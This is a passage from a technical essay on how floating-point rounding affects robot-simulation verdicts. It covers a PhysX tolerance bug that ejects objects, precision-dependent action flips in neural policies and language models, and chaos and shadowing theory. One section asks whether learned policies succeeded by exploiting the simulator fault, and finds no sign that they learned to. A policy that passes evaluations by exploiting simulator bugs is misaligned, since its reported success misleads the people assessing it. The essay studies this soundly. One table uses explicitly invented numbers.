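The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area. The right side is the gap between 1 and the next binary32 number, so it is a sensible measure of *relative* error. PhysX used it as an absolute limit on a quantity in metres to the fourth power. For a right-angled triangle with two equal sides of length s, the left side is s⁴, so PhysX rejected every such triangle with s below about 1.86 cm. If the engine measured lengths in centimetres, the same constant would reject only triangles with s below 0.19 mm. The small pieces of a thin basket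 wall often produce triangles of one or two centimetres.

After rejecting a good triangle, GJK can stop early with two points that aren't the nearest ones. PhysX then selects the wrong face of one of the pieces and reports an overlap equal to the gap between the objects plus the thickness of that piece.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the limit to 2^-46, which reduces the critical side length to 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues tested 20 false contacts outside the simulator. Version 5.3.1 reproduced all 20, and the lower limit removed all of them while leaving four real contacts unchanged. The simulator that RoboTwin uses still contained version 5.3.1, so they changed this one constant in a copy of it and ran the policies again:

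| Test with new episodes | Successes, 2^-23 | Successes, 2^-46 | Episodes with an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, five container tasks | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 12, then 0 |
| HyVLA, another policy, same tasks | 269 of 300 | 290 of 300 | 40, then 1 |
| LingBot-VA, 39 other tasks | 721 of 780 | 719 of 780 | Not compared |

The strongest result here is that almost all the artifacts disappeared. The rise from 89 to 98 is less certain by itself, because the two LingBot-VA runs used slightly different starting scenes. On the 83 scenes they shared, eight episodes succeeded only with the new constant and two only with the old one. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. HyVLA's larger test makes it much more likely that the improvement is real.

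### Successes that depended on the fault

Most of the study covers good placements that the simulator turned into failures. But some episodes with an artifact still succeeded, for example because the can flew up and landed back in the basket. These cases most resemble a plan that passes only because of the arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues tried replaying four Place Can Basket episodes with the repaired constant, which would have been the obvious way to test each of these successes. The replays left the recorded path between steps 3,499 and 5,322 (14 to 21 seconds), well before the artifact appeared near step 11,000 (about 44 seconds). The constant also affects ordinary contacts while the robot grasps the can, so by the time of the placement the repaired replay was no longer the same episode. They therefore judged the repaired engine by closed-loop runs, which measure how often a policy succeeds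 but not whether a particular success was genuine.

For individual episodes, they made a smaller change. They replayed the recorded actions and, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact to 0.2 seconds after it, limited the ejected object's separation speed to 1 m/s.

| Five container tasks | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with an artifact that became successes | 21 of 40 | 4 of 6 |
| Successes with an artifact that became failures | 10 of 19 | 3 of 4 |

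Ten of LingBot-VA's 19 successes with an artifact disappeared when a limit stopped PhysX from throwing the object. Other versions of the limit, such as applying it to both objects or to every object until the end, removed between 9 and 11. As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied the short limits to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no verdict changed, so the limit itself probably wasn't making sound plans fail.

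Some of the ten may still be false alarms, because an open-loop replay repeats recorded actions that responded to where the can landed after the original artifact.

Letting the policy choose its actions again can change the outcome by itself. In another test, Zhou and colleagues replayed 21 failed episodes up to one second before the artifact and then let LingBot-VA take over with the physics unchanged. The policy succeeded in 10 of them because it samples its actions at random and often avoided the artifact. A single closed-loop rerun that flips the outcome is therefore poor evidence that a changed setting was responsible, unless the team also runs a control with nothing changed.

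The ten lost successes show that the recorded outcomes depended on a numerical fault, but not that the policy had learned to exploit it. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which have no learned behaviour, triggered the same ejections. The artifacts also hurt far more often than they helped. On Place Can Basket, LingBot-VA succeeded in 16 of 37 episodes with an artifact and in 51 of 53 without one. If the policy had learned to exploit the fault, artifacts should have made success more likely. The study didn't run a stronger test, which would check whether further training makes the policy more likely to move into positions that trigger the fault.

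### What the other checks would have reported

Zhou and colleagues didn't use stochastic arithmetic or higher precision, so the results in the following table are inferred from the code and the recorded values, not measured. The inferences assume that each check reaches the triangle test with the objects in the recorded positions.

| Check | Expected result at the triangle test |
|---|---|
| binary64, constant kept at 2^-23 | PhysX still rejects the triangle and reports the false contact |
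| binary64, constant changed to match the format | The limit falls to 2^-52, PhysX accepts the triangle and the false contact disappears |
| Random rounding | No change, unless the triangle is extremely close to the limit |
| CADNA | No unstable branch, because all three copies are clearly on the same side |
| Shadow values | No warning, because the original and its shadow give the same comparison |

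The closest recorded value was 0.3% below the limit, so neither rounding noise nor extra digits could have closed the gap. They could change the outcome only if the right-angled triangle had a side length within a few nanometres of 1.86 cm.

The two binary64 results differ only because of how a programmer writes the constant. If the code contains the number 2^-23 itself, the fault survives. If it asks the compiler for the precision of the current number type, the fault disappears, and a team could easily conclude that rounding error had decided the outcome. The real cause would be the new limit. Running binary64 with each version of the constant separates the two explanations. (For PhysX, this would need a rewritten copy of the contact code.)

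A full rerun from the start could still change the verdict by slightly shifting the can's position before contact. If the team mistook this for a rounding problem and switched to binary64 with the same constant, the fault would remain in the next episode.

To find faults of this kind, a team can list the fixed tolerances in its contact code and rerun the episode with each one changed in turn. It can also rerun the episode with every length in the scene doubled, along with gravity, speeds and other settings that depend on length. Doubling a binary floating-point number changes only its exponent, so nearly every calculation should round exactly as before, and the robot should follow the same path at twice the size. If it doesn't, the most likely reason is a constant in the engine that didn't scale with the scene. In PhysX 5.3.1, doubling the lengths makes the left side of the triangle test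 16 times larger, so the value of 8.81 × 10^-8 recorded in one episode would become 1.4 × 10^-6 and pass easily.

The 2^-23 limit doesn't explain every false contact. On the RoboDojo benchmark, PhysX runs on a GPU and uses different contact code. Zhou and colleagues saved the state one step before an artifact in that benchmark and reran the simulation from there with different settings. The GPU version reported an overlap of about 13 mm between a tube and a rack and threw the tube out at 2.6 m/s. The CPU version found no overlap, and the tube stayed below 0.6 m/s. Replacing the rack's triangle mesh with convex pieces also removed the contact, but the cause in the code is still unknown.

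## Rounding inside a neural-network policy

The PhysX fault was in the simulator. A neural-network policy also does arithmetic, often at lower precision than the simulator's, and rounding in the policy can change which action the robot takes.

### From a rounded sum to a different action

Large networks often run in 16-bit formats to save time and memory. Half precision (binary16) has 11 significant bits. Bfloat16 has only 8, or between two and three decimal digits, because it uses more bits for the exponent to match the range of binary32. The unit roundoff of bfloat16 is 2^-8, about 0.004, which is 65,536 times that of binary32. If a policy outputs a joint angle slightly above 1 radian in bfloat16, rounding can change it by up to 0.004 radians. At the end of a half-metre arm, that is 2 mm, twice the margin of the can in the earlier example.

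Most of a network's computation consists of long sums, in which each unit adds up hundreds or thousands of weighted inputs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show that the order of addition can change the total, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 is the first or second number added, each small number is rounded away separately and the total is 1. In binary32, both orders give the same total.

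The order of additions can change between runs of the same code. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that a graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and combines them in a way that depends on how many inputs the network processes together. When a team evaluates a policy in many parallel episodes, this batch shrinks as episodes finish, and the processor may then add numbers in a different order when computing the remaining robots' actions.

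Many policies end by computing a score for each possible action and choosing the largest, an operation called argmax. Suppose a robot has to choose between gripping and lifting, and both scores are close to 5. Bfloat16 numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.03125 apart, so scores below 5.0156 round to 5 and those above it round to 5.03125. A different summation order earlier in the network might move each score by 0.006:

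| Grip and lift scores before the last rounding | Scores in bfloat16 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.020 and 5.012 | 5.03125 and 5 | Grip |
| 5.014 and 5.012 | 5 and 5 | A tie, which usually goes to the action listed first |
| 5.014 and 5.018 | 5 and 5.03125 | Lift |

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for such a switch. A rival overtakes the leader if the change in the rival's score, minus the change in the leader's, exceeds the original lead. Before the last rounding, lifting gained 0.006 and gripping lost 0.006, a difference of 0.012, which exceeds the lead of 0.008. So if rounding can't move any score by more than δ, a lead of more than 2δ is safe.

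Networks can also make discrete choices internally. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks, and *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) notes that tiny numerical differences can change which ones the model uses. Policies that output continuous joint commands may make no discrete choice at the output, so a small rounding error usually changes the command only slightly, though a contact in the simulator can still turn that small change into a different outcome.

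### What Fuzzy PyTorch measured

Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues built Fuzzy PyTorch to measure how much rounding noise changes a network's output. They compiled PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, with a modified version of Verificarlo that applies stochastic or up-down rounding, which required changing only one line of PyTorch's code. They also wrote PRISM, a library that perturbs vector instructions without splitting them up.

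They tested three trained models with 1 to 341 million parameters:

| Model | Task | Variation under random rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | Recognising handwritten digits | Accuracy stayed stable, and only the loss, a measure of prediction error, varied noticeably |
| FastSurfer | Labelling brain regions in scans | The overlap between runs was at least about 0.9985, where 1 means identical labels |
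| WavLM with a classifier | Detecting Parkinson's disease from speech | Accuracy agreed to 6.17 digits, but class probabilities to only about 4 |

Ordinary repeats of WavLM also scored 6.17 digits, so random rounding had no measurable effect on its accuracy. The class probabilities still varied, but the final step selects the class with the larger probability, which hides the variation unless the two are nearly equal. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a single close decision is stable.

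FastSurfer showed a similar problem inside the network. Its pooling layers keep the largest of several neighbouring values and record its position. In the background around the brain, the recorded position changed from run to run, presumably because the values there were nearly equal. Later processing removed the background, so the final labels hardly changed.

Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues left argmax unperturbed, along with the exponentials and logarithms mentioned earlier. Argmax had become unreliable under up-down rounding, probably because the noise changed comparisons between close values. In a policy, though, argmax picks an action from the scores, and the check is meant to detect changed comparisons between close scores.

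It is still reasonable to leave argmax itself unperturbed. Ordinary argmax compares numbers without rounding them, so adding noise inside it could cause switches between actions that can't happen in the real program. Real switches can still appear because the scores that reach argmax carry noise from earlier layers. To find them, the team should record the top two scores and the chosen action at every step of every perturbed run.

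Excluding exponentials leaves a bigger gap, because attention layers use them to weight their inputs and policies that choose actions at random use them to calculate probabilities. The check misses any rounding errors in those exponentials. The noise was also the size of binary32 rounding errors, so stable results don't show that the same network would be stable in bfloat16.

### CESTAC on PyTorch operators

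*Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (Chen, July 2026) introduced noisefloat, which applies CESTAC to neural networks and also runs on graphics processors. Noisefloat keeps the usual three copies and rounds them after each operation that PyTorch exposes.

Matrix multiplications and convolutions run inside optimised routines that noisefloat can't modify, so it runs them once for each copy and perturbs only the inputs and outputs. If the three copies of an input are too close together, noisefloat first adds noise of about the size of a rounding error. Otherwise, three identical inputs would give three identical outputs, and the multiplication could appear free of error.

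Chen tested seven stable operators and six that were deliberately unstable. In binary32, the stable ones averaged 3.5 to 6.5 reliable digits and the unstable ones at most 0.7. One unstable operator, an attention layer whose two scores differed by only 2^-29, had no reliable digits in binary32 and about 5.8 in binary64. Noisefloat classified all 13 operators correctly, but Chen had designed the faults to be severe, so this result doesn't show how often it would miss faults in ordinary networks.

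Chen then inserted similar faults into small classifiers for images and news articles, and recorded how often the three copies chose the same class. A policy check could compare actions instead. One faulty normalisation layer lost nearly all its reliable digits, but the chosen class often stayed the same because the highest score was far enough above the others. A low digit count inside a network is therefore a reason to check the decision, but it doesn't prove that the decision is unreliable.

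As with verdicts, agreement among three copies is too little evidence that a particular action is safe. Average digit counts can also mislead. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averaged about 10 reliable digits in binary32, even though that format can hold only about 7. This is probably because noisefloat counts three identical zeros as fully reliable.

The more serious limit for policies is that noisefloat doesn't change the order of the sums inside a matrix multiplication. Its added noise is only a substitute for the rounding differences that a new order would cause. The reported tests also used binary32 and binary64, not bfloat16, and didn't include a policy controlling a simulated robot.

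### Language models that change their answers

Researchers have measured the effect of precision more thoroughly in language models, which repeatedly score the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and choose one. In greedy decoding, the model always chooses the token with the highest score, so random sampling can't cause differences between runs.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 settings, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across the settings, in percentage points, for two of the models on two sets of mathematics problems:

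| Model and test | bfloat16 | binary16 | binary32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the 9.15 points correspond to fewer than three answers. The text itself changed much more. For the DeepSeek model on MATH500, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in binary32. At one such point, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setting. Under another, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

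Du and colleagues kept the hardware and batch size fixed and compared bfloat16 with binary16. Depending on the model and test, 49% to 100% of the answers differed. With the small model TinyLlama, 59 of 100 answers to mathematics problems differed, and in 30 of those the top two bfloat16 scores were exactly equal where the answers diverged. The errors inside the network were about as large when the answer stayed the same as when it changed, but the top score's lead over the second averaged 0.04 in the answers that diverged and 5.7 in the others. The size of this lead is therefore probably a better indicator than the size of the internal error of whether rounding could change a policy's output.

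Average accuracy hid much of this. With Qwen2.5-3B, 19 of 100 answers changed between right and wrong, but the changes nearly cancelled and accuracy moved only from 27% to 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, only 2% of answers changed this way.

When both runs used binary32 throughout, all of TinyLlama's answers agreed. When each run used weights already rounded to its own 16-bit format and did only the calculations in binary32, 88% agreed, because more precise arithmetic can't restore the digits lost in rounding the weights.

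Raising the precision of only part of the network had mixed results. Recalculating the last layer in binary32 when the top two scores were within 0.001 raised agreement from 41% to 63%. Extending binary32 to a normalisation step lowered agreement to 44%, because the change caused some answers to develop differently.

Batch size alone can also change an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B, both by itself and in batches of several sizes. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the answer diverged from the single-prompt answer at token 58, but in batches of 32 and 128 it matched. Matching answers at a few batch sizes therefore don't show that batch size has no effect. According to *DiFR* (2025), routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size remove much of this variation on fixed hardware.

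These rates don't apply directly to robots. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while a policy may choose among a few actions, with the top one scoring well above the others. But a policy that acts 50 times a second makes 1,000 choices in a 20-second episode. If rounding could switch one choice in a thousand, there would be a 63% chance that an episode contained at least one such choice.

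### Separating the network from the simulator

If a team raises the precision of everything at once and the verdict flips, it can't tell whether the network or the simulator was responsible. Three closed-loop reruns of a recorded success, all from the same starting state, can help separate them:

| Only the network raised | Only the simulator raised | Both raised | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
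| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | No sign that the outcome depended on precision |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails | The success depended on the network's rounding |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The success depended on the simulator's rounding |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Either source can change the outcome |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The outcome is sensitive to small changes in general, and perturbed runs are needed to show how often it flips |

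As with any higher-precision rerun, the team first has to repeat the original unchanged, but with a neural-network policy it has to do so more than once. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), an unchanged robot policy succeeded in 14 of 16 episodes of one task, but in only 8 when rerun with the same seeds. Six outcomes (38%) had changed, and the cause is unknown. A single set of reruns would be meaningless on that system. In contrast, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports no changed outcomes in four repeats of 200 episodes across two graphics processors and two computers.

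The simulator can also cause variation between repeats. *GPUSimBench* (2026) reports that simulators on graphics processors can give different results between runs even with fixed seeds, and attributes this partly to the order in which parallel threads add numbers.

Besides the precautions for any higher-precision rerun, a few details keep the comparison fair:

- Convert the stored weights to the higher precision without replacing them with a more accurate set. The conversion from 16 bits to binary32 is exact.
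- Raise the precision of the whole network, since the language-model results show that a partial change can create new differences.
- Keep the batch size fixed.
- When only the simulator changes, round its output to the format the network originally received.

The team can also test the network without feedback from the simulator by giving both versions the recorded observations and comparing their actions. *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes software for running robot policies, uses fixed inputs this way to check its calculations and measures the effects of precision changes separately in closed-loop runs. If an action switches, the team can repeat the original run with only that action replaced. If the outcome then flips, it depended on that action.

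As of December 2026, no published study appears to have made the full comparison for a control policy. *VLAQuantBench* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lowered the network's precision instead of raising it and left the simulator's unchanged, in 409 runs covering 94,574 simulated episodes. On the LIBERO benchmark, rounding the weights to 8 bits kept the success rates of all four policies within two percentage points of the original. Rounding both the weights and the inputs to each layer to 4 bits reduced the success rates of three of the four policies to zero.

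Rounding more of a policy's layers can improve its performance. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of 4-bit layers in the action-producing part of the policy π0.5 from 126 to 167, success rose from 7.0% to 70.5%. This is another reason not to judge a network's sensitivity to rounding by changing a few layers at a time.

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* comes closest to separating the two sources, but it varies the hardware instead of the precision. On LIBERO, a different CPU changed the simulator's state in all ten tasks, and in five of them the difference reached the camera images and actions. In one task, the state differed from the first step, the images from step 54, the actions from step 58 and the success signal at step 88. With a different graphics processor, the actions changed first, at step 10, and the simulator's state followed. The order doesn't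 always identify the source, because on another benchmark, SimplerEnv, a different CPU changed both the actions and the simulator's state in the first step.

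## What a changed outcome means in chaotic and contact-rich simulations

In a chaotic simulation, runs in different precisions eventually separate even if the simulator and the plan are both sound. A rerun that ends differently therefore doesn't show that the original success was false. It is more useful to ask whether an ordinary small disturbance could have changed the outcome in the same way.

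### Why chaotic trajectories always separate

A system is chaotic if its state stays within bounds while small differences in that state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast they grow. If two copies start a distance d(0) apart and are d(t) apart after time t, then

λ ≈ (1/t) · ln( d(t) / d(0) )

for a very small starting distance and a long time. A system with several variables has several exponents, and the largest determines how fast a typical difference grows. It is the long-run average of the rate L in the earlier error-growth formula.

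The standard example is the Lorenz system, three equations that Edward Lorenz derived from a model of convection. *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE* (Corless, 2025) gives its largest Lyapunov exponent as about 0.905 per unit of time. At that rate, a binary32 rounding error reaches 0.01 after about 13 time units, and a binary64 error after about 35. Corless solved the equations twice up to time 50, changing only the solver's error tolerance, from 10^-8 to 10^-9. The first variable was 2.04 in one run and −3.41 in the other. No digit of any variable agreed, although plots of the two paths looked the same.

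Corless explains this by treating each computed path as the exact solution of slightly disturbed equations. Substituting the path back into the original equations shows how large this disturbance was at each point. The disturbance never exceeded 1.6 × 10^-4 in the first run and 2.4 × 10^-5 in the second. If the model already ignores larger effects, such as trucks passing the laboratory, neither path predicts a real system better.

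A simulator can also create chaos that the equations don't contain. Corless used a fixed time step to compute a simple model of a star moving in a galaxy. The motion was regular at a step of 1.175 and looked chaotic at 1.234. The star's energy should have stayed at about 0.034, but in the chaotic-looking run it sometimes varied by twice that amount, which revealed the numerical error. Robot simulators usually take fixed steps too, so it is worth checking whether the divergence persists with a smaller step before concluding that the task itself is chaotic.

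### A true trajectory near the computed one

Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi (1987), in *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?*, asked how far a computed chaotic path can be trusted. If errors double at every step, a 50-bit calculation loses all connection with the true path from the same starting point after 50 steps, yet researchers routinely compute hundreds of thousands of steps.

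They answered that the computed path can stay close to a true path that starts from a slightly different point. They say that this true path shadows the computed one. In one example, which repeats the rule x → 3.8x(1 − x) from a start of 0.4, they proved that a true path stays within 10^-8 of the computed one for ten million steps.

Silva, Milani and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)*, claimed that this result fails on modern computers. They computed the same rule in binary64 in two algebraically equal ways, as (3.8x)(1 − x) and as 3.8(x(1 − x)). By step 51 the results were about 4.6 × 10^-8 apart, so at least one of them was more than 10^-8 from the true path that starts at 0.4. But shadowing allows the true path to start elsewhere, so this gap doesn't refute the result. A team makes the same mistake if it calls a binary32 success false merely because the binary64 trajectory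 differs.

Hammel and colleagues also conjectured that, for rounding errors of size δ, a true path typically shadows the computed one to within √δ for about 1/√δ steps. That is roughly 100 million steps in binary64 but only about 4,000 in binary32. Individual paths can be shadowed more closely and for much longer. A proof in the conference volume *EQUADIFF 7* shows that one single-precision path stays within 10^-5 of a true path for 426,000 steps.

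If a true path shadows a recorded success, the exact equations also lead to almost the same result from almost the same start. This is good evidence against a numerical fault, but Lanford (1998) points out in *Informal Remarks on the Orbit Structure of Discrete Approximations to Chaotic Maps* that it doesn't show the result is typical. One example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. A computer does this without rounding error, so the computed path is a true path. But each doubling removes one bit of the starting number, and a typical binary64 start reaches 0 after about 53 steps and stays there. If success meant coming to rest, the computer would report success from every start it can represent, even though almost every real number would keep moving forever.

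Lanford found a less obvious case in the rule x → 1 − 2x². Out of 1,000 random starts in binary64, 890 eventually settled at −1, although a typical true path never settles. For another rule, the long-run distribution in binary64 was almost indistinguishable from the exact one. Corless describes explaining why long-run statistics usually come out right as an open problem.

### Why contacts can break the guarantee

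Mathematicians can guarantee an endless shadow for smooth systems that are uniformly hyperbolic. Roughly, this means that at every state, any small difference splits into parts that grow and parts that shrink, all at definite rates. Few practical systems meet this condition, and the long shadows that Hammel and colleagues found are for particular systems that don't.

Hayes (1996) gives a simple, non-chaotic example in which an object glides at constant speed until an error slightly changes its speed. Every true path has a single constant speed, so it drifts away from the computed path either before or after the change. Hayes adds that a shadow exists if the true object may run slightly ahead of the computed one or behind it. For the Lorenz system, allowing such time shifts made the longest known shadows ten thousand times longer. A plan with no deadline can still succeed if its timing shifts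 slightly, but the shift might change the result of a success check at exactly twenty seconds.

Contacts make it much harder to find a shadow, meaning an exact trajectory that stays close to the computed one. If rounding makes a simulated can bounce off a rim instead of dropping past it, an exact trajectory with a slightly different start might still follow the can. But that same start must also reproduce every later close contact, and thirty close contacts impose thirty conditions on a state with only a few adjustable numbers. Friction makes this harder still, because an object that comes to rest loses the small differences that the shadow would need later.

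The number of growing directions can also vary from one state to another. *Efficient method for detection of periodic orbits in chaotic maps and flows* (2007) notes that systems where this variation persists have no long shadows. A walking robot may well be such a system, since each foot that lands or lifts changes the directions in which the body can move.

The best numerical comparison comes from astronomy. In *Shadowing high-dimensional Hamiltonian systems*, Hayes simulated groups of bodies that attract each other by gravity, in systems of up to 300 dimensions, with several dimensions for each body. With the force softened at short range, shadows lasted for many tens of crossing times, the time a body takes to cross the system. Without softening, each body encountered glitches at random that ended the shadow, so the typical shadow length was inversely proportional to the number of bodies.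 By analogy, contact forces that build up gradually should be easier to shadow than instant impacts, and a cluttered table should be harder to shadow than a single can.

No true trajectory shadows a simulated one through a false contact like the one behind the PhysX threshold, even briefly, because wherever the can starts, it would never leap away from a wall it hasn't touched.

### Whether averages survive

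Qin and Liao take the pessimistic view that binary64 can't give reliable long trajectories of chaotic systems. Their remedy, which they call clean numerical simulation, reduces the rounding error and the error from finite time steps until the total stays negligible for the whole run. They then repeat the run with smaller errors as a check.

One test in *Influence of round-off errors on the reliability of numerical simulations* (Qin and Liao, 2017) closely resembles a pass or fail verdict. Qin and Liao changed one parameter of the Lorenz system so that it is no longer chaotic in the long run and settles at one of two resting points, where the first variable is about 7.66 or −7.66. In binary64, the final point depended on how many parallel processes shared the work on one laptop, and it also differed between the laptop and a supercomputer. Making the time-stepping error extremely small didn't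 remove these differences. With 512 digits, all the runs reached the same point.

The 512-digit runs show where the equations lead from that exact starting point, but the sensitivity to rounding suggests that a real system released near it might end up somewhere else.

The Lyapunov exponent gives a good estimate of how many digits a chaotic simulation needs. The Lorenz system has an exponent of 0.905, so simulating it to time 10,000 loses 0.905 × 10,000 / ln 10, or about 3,930 decimal digits. Qin and Liao report that an earlier calculation to that time used 4,180 digits and that a second one with 4,515 digits confirmed the result.

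For turbulence, the question is whether rounding changes the averages. In *Clean numerical simulation of three-dimensional turbulent Kolmogorov flow*, Qin and Liao (2025) simulated a stirred fluid in a cube for 500 time units with 100 digits. A second run with 105 digits showed no distinct deviation. A conventional binary64 run on the same grid matched the 100-digit run until about time 90, but by time 100 the two flows were clearly different. The average rate at which the fluid lost energy to friction was 0.085 in binary64 and 0.098 in the 100-digit run, a gap of 13%.

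The averages did fail here, but the setup was unusually delicate. The flow started with an exact symmetry that the equations preserve and rounding destroys, much as rounding determined which way the perfectly straight Europlexus column buckled. Qin and Liao call the setup a thought experiment and accept that such a start would be very difficult to achieve in practice. The binary64 run also used a different time-stepping method, so the comparison doesn't isolate rounding. Qin and Liao recognise that many ordinary simulations agree with experiments on average. They use the term "normal chaos" for systems whose statistics are insensitive to numerical noise and "ultra-chaos" for the rest.

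Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2025) tested a more ordinary case, turbulent flow through a channel, in *Robustness and uncertainty of direct numerical simulation under the influence of rounding*. After each time step, they either rounded the whole flow state to a shorter format, to nearest or stochastically, or added random noise similar in size to the rounding error.

| Format of the state between steps | Rounding to nearest | Stochastic rounding or noise |
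|---|---|---|
| binary32 | Same statistics as binary64 | Same statistics as binary64 |
| binary16 | Distorted the fluctuations | Close to the higher-precision results |
| bfloat16 | Run did not finish | Mean flow less affected, fluctuations more so |
| 8-bit formats | The flow stopped changing | Run did not finish |

The unit roundoff of binary16 is about four trillion times that of binary64, so these averages tolerate a lot of random error. They tolerate less error from rounding to nearest, because of absorption. Karp and colleagues rounded only the state between steps, so a run entirely in binary16 could do worse.

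A policy's success rate over many starts is also an average, so it may well stay about the same when the precision changes. Whether a single recorded run succeeds can change more easily because no averaging is involved.

### How often an unchanged simulator disagrees with itself

Before blaming precision for a changed outcome, a team needs to know how often the outcome changes between runs with the same inputs and settings. Zhang, Xu and Pan (2026), in *PhysLDM*, measured this for a high-accuracy contact solver that runs on a graphics processor. They ran each of 300 scenes twice from byte-identical inputs. Each scene lasts about one second and drops a soft object about a metre in size onto the ground. The processor adds numbers in a different order each time, so the two runs differ only in their rounding.

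| Difference between the two runs at the last frame | Scenes |
|---|---|
| More than 1% of the object's size | 71 of 300 (23.7%) |
| More than 5% | 23 of 300 (7.7%) |
| More than 10% | 4 of 300 (1.3%) |

The median difference was 1.0 mm, equal to the margin of the can that stops 1 mm inside its limit. In every scene that diverged by more than 1%, the runs agreed to within a millimetre until the object hit the ground. Zhang and colleagues attribute the divergence to which edge or corner the solver computes as touching first.

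They examined one scene more closely by simulating a soft tennis racket five times. After the first step, the runs differed by at most 0.02 mm. At the end, the largest gap between matching points was 10% to 51% of the racket's size, depending on the pair of runs. They then replaced the rounding noise with a deliberate initial rotation of between 10^-8 and 10^-2 radians. The final gap was about as large for the smallest rotation as for the largest. The racket has several possible resting poses, and any small disturbance can change which one it reaches.

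These rates are the baseline for a precision test on that solver. Suppose a team reran the 300 scenes in higher precision and 70 of them ended more than 1% away from the original. That would be no evidence of an effect, because 71 scenes differed by that much when rerun with no change. If 110 did, the excess would be much too large to attribute to chance.

The same reasoning applies to verdicts. If a plan succeeds with probability p each time it runs from the same inputs, two unchanged runs disagree with probability

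2p(1 − p),

which is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5. A single failure in binary64 means little if one unchanged rerun in ten fails anyway. The team has to repeat both versions often enough to compare their success rates.

The baseline depends on the solver and the scenes. Rigid objects may diverge less often than soft ones, and an engine that always adds numbers in the same order can have a baseline of zero. In that case, any difference comes from the change in precision but may still not be a fault.

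### Telling a fragile plan from an artifact

The results of a precision test have three main interpretations. A stable plan gets the same verdict under perturbed rounding, higher precision and realistic disturbances. A fragile plan gets a different verdict under perturbed rounding, and also under disturbances that a real robot would meet. An artifact is a success that the low-precision arithmetic itself produces, so the plan passes at that precision and consistently fails at every higher one.

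A single rerun can't distinguish a fragile plan from a rounding artifact, because either can succeed in binary32 and fail in binary64. Comparing success rates over many slightly different starting positions can distinguish them. A team can choose a realistic disturbance, such as moving an object by up to 1 mm, draw a few hundred starting positions within that range, and run the same ones in each precision. If a policy is being tested, it should choose its actions afresh in every run.

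The test works because realistic disturbances are far larger than rounding errors. Near 1 m, a binary32 rounding error is at most 0.06 micrometres, about 17,000 times smaller than a 1 mm disturbance. In a sound simulator, such an error adds almost nothing to the disturbance already present. Individual runs will still end differently in the two precisions, but the success rates should agree. If they don't, rounding has an effect that a small random push can't have, such as stopping the simulation clock or absorbing a slow movement.

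This table shows the pattern for three plans that all passed in binary32. **The numbers are invented.**

| Plan | Recorded start in binary32, binary64 and 113 bits | Successes from 200 displaced starts, binary32 | Same starts, binary64 | Same starts, 113 bits | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass, pass, pass | 198 | 199 | 198 | Stable |
| B | Pass, fail, fail | 104 | 97 | 101 | Fragile |
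| C | Pass, fail, fail | 193 | 4 | 5 | Artifact |

Plans B and C look identical on the recorded start. Over the displaced starts, B succeeds about half the time in every format. Its rates differ by at most 3.5 percentage points, and chance often produces gaps of up to 10 points in samples of this size. C's success rate drops from 96.5% to 2% between formats, which chance can't explain. B needs more margin, but C's drop has to be fixed in the simulator.

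A plan's outcome may change with precision from the recorded start, even though the plan succeeds from 198 of the 200 displaced starts in every precision. In that case the plan is good, and the recorded start lies near a rare boundary. Another plan may succeed from the recorded start in every precision but fail from all the displaced ones, as the version of Muller's sequence that stays near 5 would. Its success is mathematically genuine but useless in practice.

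Realistic displacements also prevent a fragile plan from appearing sound in higher precision. If a pole starts exactly upright and only rounding disturbs it, the error-growth formula predicts that its tilt will exceed 0.01 radians after about 12 time constants in binary32 and 32 in binary64. A check that the tilt is still below that limit after 20 time constants therefore fails in binary32 and passes in binary64. With a starting tilt of 0.001 radians, the pole exceeds the limit after 2.3 time constants in both formats, so the success rates agree and show that the plan is fragile.

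A displacement can also be too large to reveal an artifact. If the artifact appears only when the can lands within 0.1 mm of a certain spot, moving the start by 1 mm will usually avoid it. The success rate will then be low in every precision, and the plan will look fragile. Repeating the test with displacements of 0.01 mm would show the difference in success rate between precisions.

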